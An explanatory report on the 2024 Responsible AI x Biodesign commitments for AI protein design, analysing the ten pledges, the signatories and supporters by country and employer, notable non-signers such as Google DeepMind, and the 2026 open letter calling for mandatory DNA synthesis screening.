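# Who signed the 2024 Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments on protein design

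## What the signatories agreed to and how the list grew

Responsible AI x Biodesign is an initiative by scientists who design proteins with artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 March 2024 its organisers released a voluntary statement on how people in the field should develop and share their software. Signatories agree to ten commitments, including buying synthetic DNA only from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. More than 90 scientists had signed when the statement came out, and the list had 186 names in April 2025.

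Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's function depends largely on its shape. A protein designer chooses a shape or function and looks for a chain that will produce it. AI models now do much of that searching. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe the main tools in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, a comment to the US government from users and developers of the Rosetta protein-modelling software. RFdiffusion generates a three-dimensional backbone. ProteinMPNN proposes amino acid sequences that could fold into that backbone. AlphaFold2 predicts the structure of a given sequence, so the designer can discard candidates that would probably fold wrongly. The designer then orders DNA that encodes the remaining candidates and uses it to produce the proteins. South Korea and the United Kingdom have approved a computationally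 designed COVID-19 vaccine.

Somebody could follow the same steps to make a toxin or a more dangerous virus. The month the statement was released, Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, reported that scientists and security experts feared terrorist or criminal abuse. Developers cannot simply train these models to refuse bad requests, as chatbot makers try to do, because a string of amino acids does not show what the user wants it for. A model that predicts how well a viral protein binds to a human receptor could help someone develop a drug or find a more dangerous variant. The concern has since grown. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for a layered system of defence after scientists used AI to produce novel viruses.

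A protein design harms nobody while it exists only on a computer, and the 2026 review *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* places the risk at the point where someone makes the protein. Much of the 2024 statement therefore concerns DNA synthesis screening, in which a manufacturer checks each order and the customer who placed it for signs of danger before shipping.

### From a summit in Seattle to a conference in Boston

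The statement grew out of a summit on 25 October 2023 at the Institute for Protein Design, a research centre at the University of Washington in Seattle. The institute's director, David Baker, won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the guests were protein researchers, funders, the White House science office and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and DNA synthesis. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the "explicit model" was the 1975 Asilomar conference, which drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA.

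After the summit, the institute announced that it would help write voluntary guidelines for researchers. Within days, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It set reporting requirements for developers who used more than 10^23 computing operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences (Rosetta Commons, 2025). The education company DeepLearning.AI suggested in its article *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* that the scientists' pledge might reassure the public and head off onerous regulation.

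*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (Carter, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) names ten people who prepared the text. Only two of them are signatories: Jeffrey Gray, of Johns Hopkins University, and Alexander Rives, whom the list places at New York University. Five are on a separate list of supporters: Lynda Stuart, Claire Qureshi, Andrew Hebbeler, Samuel Curtis and Claudia Emerson. Haydon, Nicholas Randolph and Sarah R. Carter are on neither list. Most of the drafters did not take on the commitments they wrote because only developers of protein AI may sign. Protein designers did not write the statement alone, as the group included a communications officer (Haydon), a member of an ethics institute (Emerson) and an employee of the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio (Qureshi).

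The organisers announced the commitments in Boston at Winter RosettaCon, a meeting of the community around Rosetta Commons. Baker founded that consortium in 2003 with former members of his laboratory, and it includes developers and scientists from more than 100 academic and private laboratories.

### The ten commitments

Several of the ten are broad enough that it is hard to imagine a protein designer objecting to them, or an outsider catching one in breach. Signatories promise:

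- to do research that benefits society and refrain from work likely to cause overall harm (commitment 1)
- to support the response to disease outbreaks and other emergencies (2)
- to support better methods of DNA screening (4) and of evaluating software for risk (6)
- to communicate the benefits and risks of their research (9)
- to revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers to the field (10)

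The other four describe conduct that someone outside the laboratory could at least in principle check.

**Buying DNA (commitment 3).** Signatories will obtain synthetic DNA only from providers that demonstrate "industry-standard biosecurity screening practices". This is the most concrete promise of the ten, because a laboratory's supplier either screens or does not. Carter and colleagues suggest that signatories draw up a list of acceptable manufacturers, and that screening become a condition of publication, which would give journals a way to check. Baker and Church, two of the best-known signatories, had proposed more six weeks earlier. In *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), they wanted repositories to hold all synthetic gene sequences and synthesis data, for use only in emergencies. None of the ten commitments mentions such a record.

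The promise still matters because screening remains largely voluntary for American suppliers. In June 2026, Baker and the heads of several AI companies asked the US government to make it a legal requirement, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

**Evaluating software (commitment 5).** Signatories will "continuously evaluate" their protein design software and seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful risks. The possible ways listed for carrying this out include evaluation "prior to release" and limits on releasing any system whose risks the developer cannot resolve, but the commitment itself does not mention release. The document states elsewhere that developers have a duty to assess risks before they share a system widely. The drafters clearly had a pre-release risk assessment in mind, but a signatory who skipped one could argue that the commitment's wording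 did not require it.

A signatory can also publish a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, without breaking the commitment. Carter and colleagues make openness the starting point for every decision about release, and warn against overstating risks as an excuse for closed science. In a survey by Curtis and colleagues, most respondents from the Rosetta community did not find credible the safety reasons that developers had given for restricting access to protein design tools.

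What counts as an evaluation is also unsettled. Nine months after the launch, Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for assessing biological AI models for risk. They described four teams that had tried to assess models, using methods that ranged from interviewing outside experts to calculating what share of the viruses in the training data infect humans and other mammals. They knew of no team that had decided in advance what result would require it to act. None of their survey respondents gave an example of assessing a model for risk, although many may have been users of such models rather than developers. An outsider can see whether a paper reports a risk assessment, but judging the quality of the assessment is much harder, and a missing report does not prove that no assessment was done.

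**Meeting regularly (commitment 7).** Signatories agreed to review the field's capabilities and risks at "regular, secure meetings". There has been some follow-up. Curtis, who became the first biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons in 2024, ran biosecurity sessions at its conferences that August and November. In January 2025 he co-hosted an in-person workshop of about 40 people in Washington, with the stated purpose of advancing the statement's implementation. The workshop's recommendations, published that June in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), included building forums for sustained contact between scientists and policy specialists, which suggests that a regular series did not yet exist.

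**Reporting concerns (commitment 8).** Signatories agreed to report "concerning research practices", such as an intent to use protein design for harm. Right after the summit, the institute had given this duty as its example of a useful guideline. But the drafters gave only a few examples of concerning practices, not a definition, and said reports should go to "appropriate authorities" without naming an office. Reports would probably stay confidential too, so this is the hardest of the four commitments for an outsider to check.

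Each signatory should carry out the ten commitments in whatever way is appropriate for that person. DeepLearning.AI's article called the commitments long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions. That is fair for most of them, but less so for commitment 3, which any laboratory could start to follow with its next order.

### Who may sign, and what a signature binds

Haydon told GeekWire that active developers of AI for biomolecular structure prediction or design could sign the commitments. Anyone could endorse the statement by joining a separate list of supporters. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signatories as scientists "who lead research teams" and invites all senior researchers in the field to join them. The two descriptions do not quite match, since a doctoral student who builds a new design model is an active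 developer but does not lead a team. Together, they give the usual meaning of "signatory", a senior researcher who develops AI for protein structure or design and has agreed to the ten commitments.

People sign the commitments as individuals, and companies cannot sign. UW Medicine, the University of Washington's medical school, stated in *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's institution. Generate:Biomedicines, a firm that designs protein drugs, likewise describes several of its senior staff as "individual signatories" in its policy *Responsible Use of AI* (2026). The April 2025 list includes three people from the firm.

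Nobody enforces the commitments, and the organisers said at the launch that they did not intend to. Asked what effect the statement would have without enforcement, Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and said he expected close collaboration with funders, publishers and policymakers. Those bodies have some leverage, since a funder can attach conditions to a grant and a journal can reject a paper.

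The number of signatures is therefore hard to interpret. A signature from the head of a laboratory may affect the whole group's work, because that person usually has a say in where the group buys its DNA and when it releases a model. But it commits only the person who signed, so a postdoctoral researcher who writes the code but hasn't signed has no obligation, either in that laboratory or in their next job. Three signatures from one company may also affect less work than one from the head of a large academic group.

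Commitment 10, in which signers promise to share the commitments with new members of the field, is the only formal way the commitments reach others in a signer's laboratory. Some of this sharing has happened. Rosetta Commons (2024) planned for Curtis to visit member laboratories and lead discussions of the statement, and he and Gray later wrote a biosecurity module for protein design courses at Johns Hopkins.

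### Counting the names

The published totals differ, partly because the list was growing and partly, it seems, because people were counting different things. *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (Boyle, 2024) gives the launch-day figure, which GeekWire then raised in an updated report. The technology news site The Decoder gave an exact number in an undated article. Rosetta Commons published *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a letter to the consortium's community, a week after the launch.

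| Date | Count | Source | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2024 | More than 90 | Boyle | Launch day |
| Soon after (undated update) | More than 100 | GeekWire | Places Yann LeCun among the supporters |
| Undated | 131 | The Decoder | Places LeCun among the signatories |
| 15 March 2024 | 154, from 28 countries | Rosetta Commons | Places LeCun and Raj Panjabi among the signers |
| 2024 (no month) | Over 170 | Institute for Protein Design | Scientists who lead research teams |
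| 24 April 2025 | 186 | Carter and colleagues | Signatories only; 48 supporters on a separate list |

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, is a supporter. GeekWire identified him as one in 2024, and he was still on the supporters' list in April 2025. He is easy to mistake for a signatory because on launch day he shared the statement online with the single word "Signed.", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He added that regulators should control protein synthesis machines and leave AI research alone. Panjabi, a former White House official for global health security, is also a supporter.

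If Rosetta Commons named two supporters as signers, its total of 154 may include the other supporters too. The country figures also suggest this. In April 2025 the 186 signatories came from 23 countries. The supporters add five more (Argentina, Botswana, Eswatini, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe), for a total of 28, the same number Rosetta Commons gave a year earlier. UW Medicine had reported more than 20 countries when the total was just over 100 signatories. If 154 signatories had come from 28 countries, at least five countries would have had to drop off the list over the next year, even as the number of signatories grew.

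The combined count seems the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from lists a year apart, and nobody at Rosetta Commons has confirmed it. The match could also be a coincidence, or the organisers could have moved some early signers to the supporters' list after checking who was a developer. The Decoder's 131 may have the same flaw, though one misplaced name is weak evidence.

How fast the list grew depends on whether the 154 were all signatories or included supporters. If all were signatories, about five in six of the names on the April 2025 list were there within a week, and the first week brought roughly two-thirds of everyone who joined after launch day. If the 154 included supporters, at least 106 were signatories, or 57% of the eventual total, assuming that no supporters had left by April 2025, when there were 48. On either reading, about half of the signatures were in place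 on launch day and most came by the end of the first week. On the first reading the list nearly stopped growing after 15 March, but the second allows for as many as 80 later signatures.

No later document gives a total above 186. The institute's page, which mentions work from 2025, still gives over 170 for 2024, and the Generate:Biomedicines policy of February 2026 cites the statement without a count.

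## Who is on the list, by country, employer and role

The counts below come from a stored copy of *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, which shows both lists as they stood on 24 April 2025. Each entry gives a name, an employer and a country, but almost never a job title, so it is much harder to tell what signatories do than where they work.

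Just over half of the 186 signatories work in the United States, and a little under a quarter have a company or investment firm among their employers. At least three in ten have a documented tie to the community around the Rosetta software.

### Countries

Six people list two countries, and each counts once in both. Jens Meiler, for example, works at Leipzig University and at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, so he counts toward both Germany and the United States. The country figures below therefore add up to 192.

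| Country | Signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 16 |
| Germany | 9 |
| Canada, France | 7 each |
| China | 6 |
| Australia, Denmark | 5 each |
| Switzerland | 4 |
| Israel, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden | 3 each |
| Austria, Mexico | 2 each |
| Belgium, Chile, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Slovenia | 1 each |

Five of the 105 signatories who list the United States also list another country. Without them, the United States still has a majority, with 100 names, or 54% of the list. The United States, Canada and Europe together account for 163 people, nearly nine in ten.

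That leaves 23 signatories for the rest of the world, 14 of them in China, Australia and Japan. All six signatories in China are at universities or a medical research institute, so no Chinese company appears. Two signatories are in Mexico and one is in Chile, the only three in Latin America. Nobody gives an address in India or Africa. The signatories promise to "work toward greater inclusion of the global community", and the list suggests they still had a lot to do in April 2025.

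Each country listed is where the person works, which may differ from their nationality or their employer's home country. For example, Kristine Deibler of Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, gives her country as the United States.

### Employers

Forty-three signatories (23%) name at least one company or investment firm. Five of them also name a university, including Gevorg Grigoryan, who lists both Generate:Biomedicines and Dartmouth College. The other 38 list only business affiliations.

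Three more signatories work at the Los Alamos, Argonne and Pacific Northwest national laboratories in the US. Most of the remaining 140 are at universities, hospitals and research institutes, with a few at non-profit organisations such as the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. No university accounts for a large share of the list, and the University of Washington, whose institute organised the effort, has four signatories, as do Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

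Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other businesses, has the most signatories of any company, with four. Generate:Biomedicines has three, including Grigoryan. Profluent, which trains language models on protein sequences to design new proteins, has two, as do Microsoft, Google DeepMind, the drug maker Merck, the ingredients company dsm-firmenich and the start-up DreamFold. Most of the other business signatories are the only ones from their companies. Apart from Merck, the big drug companies have few signatories, with one each from Novo Nordisk and Moderna.

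The figure of 43 is probably too low, because a listed affiliation can omit a company tie. Alexander Rives, one of the two signatories who helped to draft the statement, is the clearest case. His entry gives only New York University, where he was still completing a doctorate when he joined MIT's faculty in September 2024, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Alex Rives*. But in June 2024, three months after the commitments' launch, *Meta axed his AI biology research team* (Goldman, 2024) named him as the founder of EvolutionaryScale, a start-up with $142 million to develop AI models of proteins. Amazon's launch announcement for the company's ESM3 model called him co-founder and chief scientist.

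Rives's entry was accurate but left out the job most relevant to a pledge about AI development, so a search of the list for EvolutionaryScale would find only Neil Thomas. The entry was also out of date by April 2025, when Rives had been at MIT for seven months. He has since moved again, and Biohub's *Alex Rives* describes him as head of science at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

John Karanicolas may be a similar case. He signed under Fox Chase Cancer Center, but a Rosetta Commons directory from April 2026 lists him as head of computational drug discovery at the drug company AbbVie. He could have changed jobs after signing. Baker and Church have co-founded biotechnology companies, but each is listed only under his university. The share of signatories with some commercial interest in protein design must therefore be higher than 23%, but we can't tell from the list how much higher.

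### The best-known signatories

David Baker is notable on the list mainly as a developer of protein design tools. His research group created RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). The label "2024 Nobel Laureate" beside his name was added later, because he won the prize seven months after the statement came out.

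Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology was the Nobel laureate in the launch publicity. She shared the 2018 chemistry prize for directed evolution, a laboratory method that predates current AI models and improves enzymes by making many variants, keeping the best and repeating the process. GeekWire noted that Arnold was co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers and that Eric Horvitz was a member.

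George Church, a Harvard geneticist, helped develop modern methods of reading and making DNA and has worked on biosecurity policy for more than 20 years. His fame gives the list only limited independence from Baker's institute, because he sits on the institute's advisory board and conversations at its 2023 summit inspired his editorial with Baker.

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an AI specialist, has done perhaps the most visible work on commitment 4, the promise to support better DNA screening. While preparing for the same summit, he began working with Baker and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who also signed, on how AI-designed toxins might get past screening (The Tech, 2025). Microsoft reports that the wider project under Horvitz showed that such toxins could evade the systems then in use, and led to more robust screening.

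Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Five of the paper's 12 authors are on one of the two lists. Wittmann and Horvitz are signatories, and Tessa Alexanian, James Diggans and Kevin Flyangolts are supporters. The project began before the statement existed, so the pledge cannot have caused it. Some of the people who signed were already doing the work described in commitment 4.

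### Makers of widely used models

Several less famous signatories matter at least as much to the subject, because they lead the groups that build biological AI models. Rives started the ESM project at Meta's AI research laboratory, where, according to the Broad Institute, his team developed the first large transformer language models for proteins. These models learn patterns from huge numbers of protein sequences, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. ESM3, the version EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together, so a user can specify some of these and have the model fill in the rest.

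The company says that training ESM3 took about 10^24 computing operations, more than any other known model in biology at the time. That is ten times the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

Elodie Laine and Alessandra Carbone of Sorbonne University, both signatories, developed GEMME, a model that predicts how mutations affect a protein. Curtis and colleagues called it one of the most effective models for predicting the effects of changes in viral proteins, and noted that a typical laptop can train it in minutes. They used it to argue that computing power is a poor measure of risk. It also makes the signature of a small academic group more significant than its budget suggests.

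Others on the list include:

- Brian Hie of Stanford and Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, who led work on Evo, a model trained on DNA
- Debora Marks and Pascal Notin of Harvard, whose work includes EVEscape, a model that predicts how viruses may mutate
- Minkyung Baek of Seoul National University, the lead developer of the structure predictor RoseTTAFold

Curtis and colleagues found four teams that assessed their own models for risk. Leaders of two of them, the teams behind Evo and ESM3, are on the list.

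The people who did much of the hands-on work are often missing from the list. RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN are the two design tools most closely associated with the statement's organisers. The head of the laboratory that developed them signed, but Joseph Watson, first author of the RFdiffusion paper, and Justas Dauparas, first author of the ProteinMPNN paper, did not. This fits the invitation to senior researchers who lead teams, and is little evidence of either man's views.

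### Ties to Rosetta and to Baker's laboratory

Rosetta Commons members are probably well represented among the signatories, since the launch took place at a Rosetta conference and Jeffrey Gray, one of the drafters, directs the consortium. Curtis and colleagues wrote that many in the community had helped draft the commitments and had signed them, but gave no number.

*Labs*, the directory of the Rosetta Commons consortium, names 109 people in its April 2026 version, and 56 of them are signatories. They make up roughly 30% of the signatories and about half of the directory. Membership involves more than casual use of the software. An existing member must nominate each new one, and members must contribute code or other work and attend a meeting every year.

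The figure has errors in both directions. Some of the 56 may have joined the consortium after signing, since the directory is a year newer than the list. The directory also misses people who helped build Rosetta and then went into industry, because membership is meant for heads of academic, non-profit and government laboratories. Only two of the 43 signatories with business affiliations are in the directory.

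At least three more signatories have clear ties to Rosetta. Brian Weitzner of Outpace Bio and David Nannemann of Rosetta Design Group both sat on the Rosetta Commons board in 2022–23. Weitzner and René de Jong, who signed under dsm-firmenich, also co-wrote *Macromolecular modeling and design in Rosetta* (Koehler Leman et al.), a paper by the consortium on its software. These three bring the total to 59 people, or 32% of the list. A full search of Rosetta's past contributors would probably find more.

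The tie is strongest at the top of the organisation, where ten of the 14 people on that 2022–23 board signed. The 56 signatories in the Rosetta directory also widen the list's geographical spread, from 18 countries to 23. They include five of the six signatories in China and every signatory from Austria, Belgium, Chile, Poland and Slovenia. Word of the statement most likely travelled through a professional network that already had members in those places.

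Neither the list nor the directory shows how many signatories trained under Baker, so counting them would require checking each person's career. Brian Kuhlman and Tanja Kortemme were both postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory. But being in the directory does not mean that someone trained under him. William DeGrado is in it, and he published a designed protein channel in 1988, 15 years before Rosetta Commons existed.

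About two-thirds of the signatories have no Rosetta tie in any of these records, including Arnold, Church, Horvitz, Rives and nearly everyone from a company. The Rosetta consortium is still the largest single community on the list identifiable from these records.

Members of the same network did much of the follow-up. Three signatories, Gray, Nannemann and Weitzner, co-wrote the 2025 workshop report by Rivera and colleagues, which has 12 authors. All three were on the Rosetta board in 2022–23. Two other signatories, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and Clara Schoeder of Leipzig University, gave talks on protein design at a reception the evening before the workshop, to an audience that included policymakers (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). Schoeder is also in the directory.

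### The 48 supporters

The supporters are mostly people who would have to deal with the consequences of protein design, or who make policy about it. Nine come from five organisations that work on biosecurity or national security: the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and NTI | bio. Some had already studied the regulation of protein design tools. Alexanian and Samuel Curtis, for instance, co-wrote *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023), which appeared four months before the statement.

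Three supporters are labelled as former US officials: Raj Panjabi; Rick Bright, who ran the agency that develops medical defences against biological threats; and Mark Dybul, who was the global AIDS coordinator. Dybul's entry is another that omits a company tie. It places him at Georgetown University, but GeekWire identified him in 2024 as chief executive of Renovaro Biosciences.

A few signatories work in the synthetic DNA industry, on which commitment 3 depends. Emily Leproust is at Twist Bioscience, which manufactures synthetic DNA. Diggans represents the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders, and Flyangolts is at Aclid, which sells screening software. Their support suggests that at least some of the industry was content for customers to insist on screening, which also benefits companies that already screen.

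Yann LeCun is the best-known AI researcher among the supporters. Katie Link of Hugging Face, another supporter, is arguably more directly involved with the problem, because developers publish model weights on her company's platform. Ginkgo has four signatories and two supporters, more names in total than any other organisation.

Thirty-seven of the 48 supporters (77%) are in the United States, an even higher share than among the signatories. All five people based in Africa are on the supporters' list, and none of them has taken on the ten commitments. Three work for the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, one for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and one for Market Access Africa.

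Some supporters also helped fund or carry out the work. Sentinel Bio, where Claire Qureshi works, helped fund Curtis's fellowship at Rosetta Commons. At CEPI, Newton Wahome is a signatory and Andrew Hebbeler, the director of biosecurity, is a supporter. Lynda Stuart, a former executive director of Baker's institute, later co-chaired a 2025 US National Academies study of AI and biosecurity that the Department of Defense had requested, according to the Institute for Protein Design.

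At least one supporter of the voluntary pledge thought voluntary measures were not enough. Two and a half years after the launch, Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that AI biosecurity also needs clear triggers for action, set before a crisis begins.

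## Who did not sign, and what is known of their reasons

No eligible protein designer appears to have publicly refused to sign the commitments. Google DeepMind came closest to giving a reason for not signing, in a two-sentence email to a reporter.

Some people who did not sign, including Ian Haydon, were ineligible because they do not develop AI models of proteins. Haydon did not join the supporters either, but he is unlikely to have opposed the statement, because he helped write it.

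Most of the eligible people who did not sign have said nothing about it. Anthony Gitter, who builds machine-learning models of proteins at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, co-wrote the workshop report with Rivera and others. His name was not on the list of signatories in April 2025, three months after the workshop. He may have objected to some of the wording, or he may never have got round to signing.

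No public record shows whom the organisers asked to sign, so a missing name does not mean that person refused. UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit* describes the guests at the 2023 summit only in general terms, and the open invitation on the Institute for Protein Design's website does not show who was approached directly. Some of those who did not sign may never have heard of the statement.

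### Google DeepMind

DeepMind had used AlphaFold to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but GeekWire noted at the launch that none of the company's researchers were among the early signers. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was committed to responsible development "in line with Google's AI principles", and cited its consultation with outside experts before it released AlphaFold as an example.

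The spokesperson seemed to imply that DeepMind already had rules of its own, but did not object to any of the ten commitments or mention a company policy against signing. Having its own rules is not quite a reason for staying off the list, since two Microsoft scientists signed even though Microsoft had rules too. Microsoft had joined Google and five other companies in making voluntary AI commitments to the White House in July 2023.

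DeepMind gave a much fuller account of its precautions two months later, when it announced AlphaFold 3. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) explained how the company had decided the model was safe to release. An internal team worked with the AlphaFold developers and outside experts to identify possible harms and benefits and judge how likely and how large each would be. A company council on responsibility and safety then reviewed the assessment. Since the start of the AlphaFold project, DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security.

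The company also compared AlphaFold 3 with what people could already use, including a public database that includes viral protein structures. It concluded that the model did not materially increase risk beyond that of other available structure predictors. As an experiment, it planned to block a small number of viral protein sequences on the website where scientists run AlphaFold 3.

This is close to what signatories agree to do under commitment 5, though DeepMind was judging its own product. The comparison with existing tools is also a fairly weak test, because each model in a series could pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, even if the total increase in risk was large.

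Griffin and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold is not a "biodesign tool" and needs "a distinct biosecurity approach". They did not give this as a reason for not signing the protein design commitments, which the organisers had also opened to developers of structure prediction. Minkyung Baek, who led the development of a rival structure predictor, signed. In the DeepMind document, Griffin and colleagues mention the White House commitments and two industry and civil society forums, but not the protein designers' statement.

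DeepMind also had a protein design model, AlphaProteo, which it announced in September 2024. AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. According to FMAI Hub's *AlphaProteo*, the model's developers were working on biosecurity with outside experts, including the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Two DeepMind researchers, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi, had signed by April 2025. Zambaldi is first author on the AlphaProteo paper. Neither seems to have explained the decision, but their signatures make it unlikely that DeepMind had a blanket ban on signing, at least by then.

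Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, had still not signed. Neither had Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president who wrote the AlphaFold 3 document with seven others. Jumper was clearly eligible, since he led the development of AlphaFold. Hassabis's eligibility is less clear, because he is the chief executive of a large company rather than the head of a research team.

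Openness is one possible reason for not signing, but this is a guess, and nobody at DeepMind has publicly cited it. The statement favours openness, whereas DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 as a web service that gave scientists most of its capabilities. The commitments themselves, however, do not require anyone to publish a model.

Google DeepMind has since taken on work that resembles some of the commitments. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt SynthID, its hidden watermark for AI output, to biological sequences, so that DNA manufacturers could look for the mark when they screen orders. A signatory could report the same project as progress on commitment 4.

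### Isomorphic Labs, Nvidia and Chinese companies

Nobody on the April 2025 list lists Isomorphic Labs, Nvidia or a Chinese company as their employer. A few of these companies' employees could still be listed under a university, as Alexander Rives was.

**Isomorphic Labs** is a drug discovery company that Hassabis also leads. It developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind and has since built its own drug design model, IsoDDE. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), an outside catalogue of developers' precautions, reports that both companies assessed AlphaFold 3 for misuse and consulted experts.

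Isomorphic also put its name to DeepMind's 2026 announcement. Isomorphic has set up a unit that will use IsoDDE to design medical countermeasures during outbreaks, which is much like commitment 2. There is less evidence of how it guards against misuse. The two companies describe a four-step safety process of threat modelling, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, but their example is Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The announcement does not separately describe how Isomorphic tests IsoDDE.

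**Nvidia**, best known for chips, also builds protein models. In March 2025 its researchers published Proteina, which generates protein backbones. They had also worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, the successor to the DNA model Evo. As a biosecurity safeguard, the Evo 2 team left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The Nvidia staff who worked on Evo 2 do not appear on the list of signatories.

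**Chinese companies** were also building relevant models. ByteDance's Protenix and Baidu's HelixFold3 are structure predictors modelled on AlphaFold 3, and their developers would have been eligible to sign. Neither company's name appears on the list of signatories, but this does not show what precautions ByteDance or Baidu takes.

OpenAI is a borderline case because it had no publicly known protein model when the statement came out. By January 2025 it had built one, GPT-4b micro, with the biotechnology start-up Retro Biosciences, to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Its developers could presumably have signed, but nobody on the April 2025 list gives OpenAI as an employer. Anthropic had released only general-purpose language models by then, so its absence means very little.

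### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

Some people who did not sign the commitments later signed an open letter demanding regulation. Two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, published the letter to US legislators on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Its signers want a law that makes screening compulsory for DNA manufacturers and for companies that make laboratory machines for printing DNA.

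FAI's copy of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) had 127 names in early December 2026. They included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but relatively few of the 2024 signatories.

| Person | 2024 statement, as of April 2025 | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| David Baker | Signatory | Signed |
| Eric Horvitz | Signatory | Signed |
| George Church | Signatory | Absent |
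| Frances Arnold | Signatory | Absent |
| Lucy Colwell, Vinicius Zambaldi | Signatories | Absent |
| Demis Hassabis, Pushmeet Kohli | Absent | Signed |
| John Jumper | Absent | Absent |
| Emily Leproust | Supporter | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Supporter | Absent |

The only other person on both lists is Ankit Gupta, assuming both entries refer to the same person. He signed in 2024 under Ginkgo Bioworks and in 2026 as a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator. The name Christopher W. Woods also appears on both lists, but one is at the University of Edinburgh and the other is a professor of global health at Duke University, so they are probably two people.

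That makes three of the 186 signatories, or less than 2%. The overlap with the supporters is much larger, at 13 of 48. The 13 include Twist Bioscience chief executive Leproust, James Diggans, Kevin Flyangolts, Mark Dybul and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Claire Qureshi is the only one of the statement's ten drafters who signed the letter.

Another supporter, Piers Millett, appears in an earlier copy of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* but not in the December one.

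The difference probably reflects who organised the letter more than what protein designers think of screening. Two policy think tanks wrote to American legislators, and many of the 2024 supporters work on American biosecurity policy. The 81 signatories who work entirely outside the United States had less reason to join an appeal to Congress.

Church's absence in particular should not count as opposition. In January 2024, he and Baker proposed emergency repositories that would hold a broader record of DNA synthesis than the one described in the letter. The letter's signatories ask providers to record their orders so that investigators could trace a threat that slipped through screening. These records matter because a customer could split a dangerous sequence into several orders that each look harmless.

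### A duty on DNA sellers

Hassabis and Kohli are not among the signatories of the voluntary pledge, but they support a legal duty that would apply to companies that sell DNA, not to developers of AI models. The same is true of the Senate's screening bill, which would require "gene synthesis providers" to screen orders and customers, according to Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

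An AI company therefore gave up little by signing the letter. Even if Congress did everything the signers wanted, DeepMind could continue to release models as before. Commitment 5, by contrast, concerns the developer's own software, so someone could support compulsory DNA screening but oppose any outside say over when to release a model. LeCun's post on the day of the 2024 launch came close to that position.

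Hassabis probably does not share this view. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for more "systematic" regulation of AI, funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and accountable to the US government. Owen Larter, DeepMind's head of frontier AI policy, told Axios that the leading laboratories were "in agreement" on rigorous testing before release. But both men were talking about frontier AI, and their remarks don't settle whether a small, specialised protein model should face the same tests.

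Executives of the DNA sellers Twist, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM signed, asking for a duty on their own businesses. They may have commercial reasons as well as safety ones, because a company that screens its orders has to compete with others that save money by not screening.

As of 12 November 2026, Congress had not passed the Senate bill, S. 3741, or its House counterpart, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged the bills' sponsors to combine them for passage early in the next Congress.

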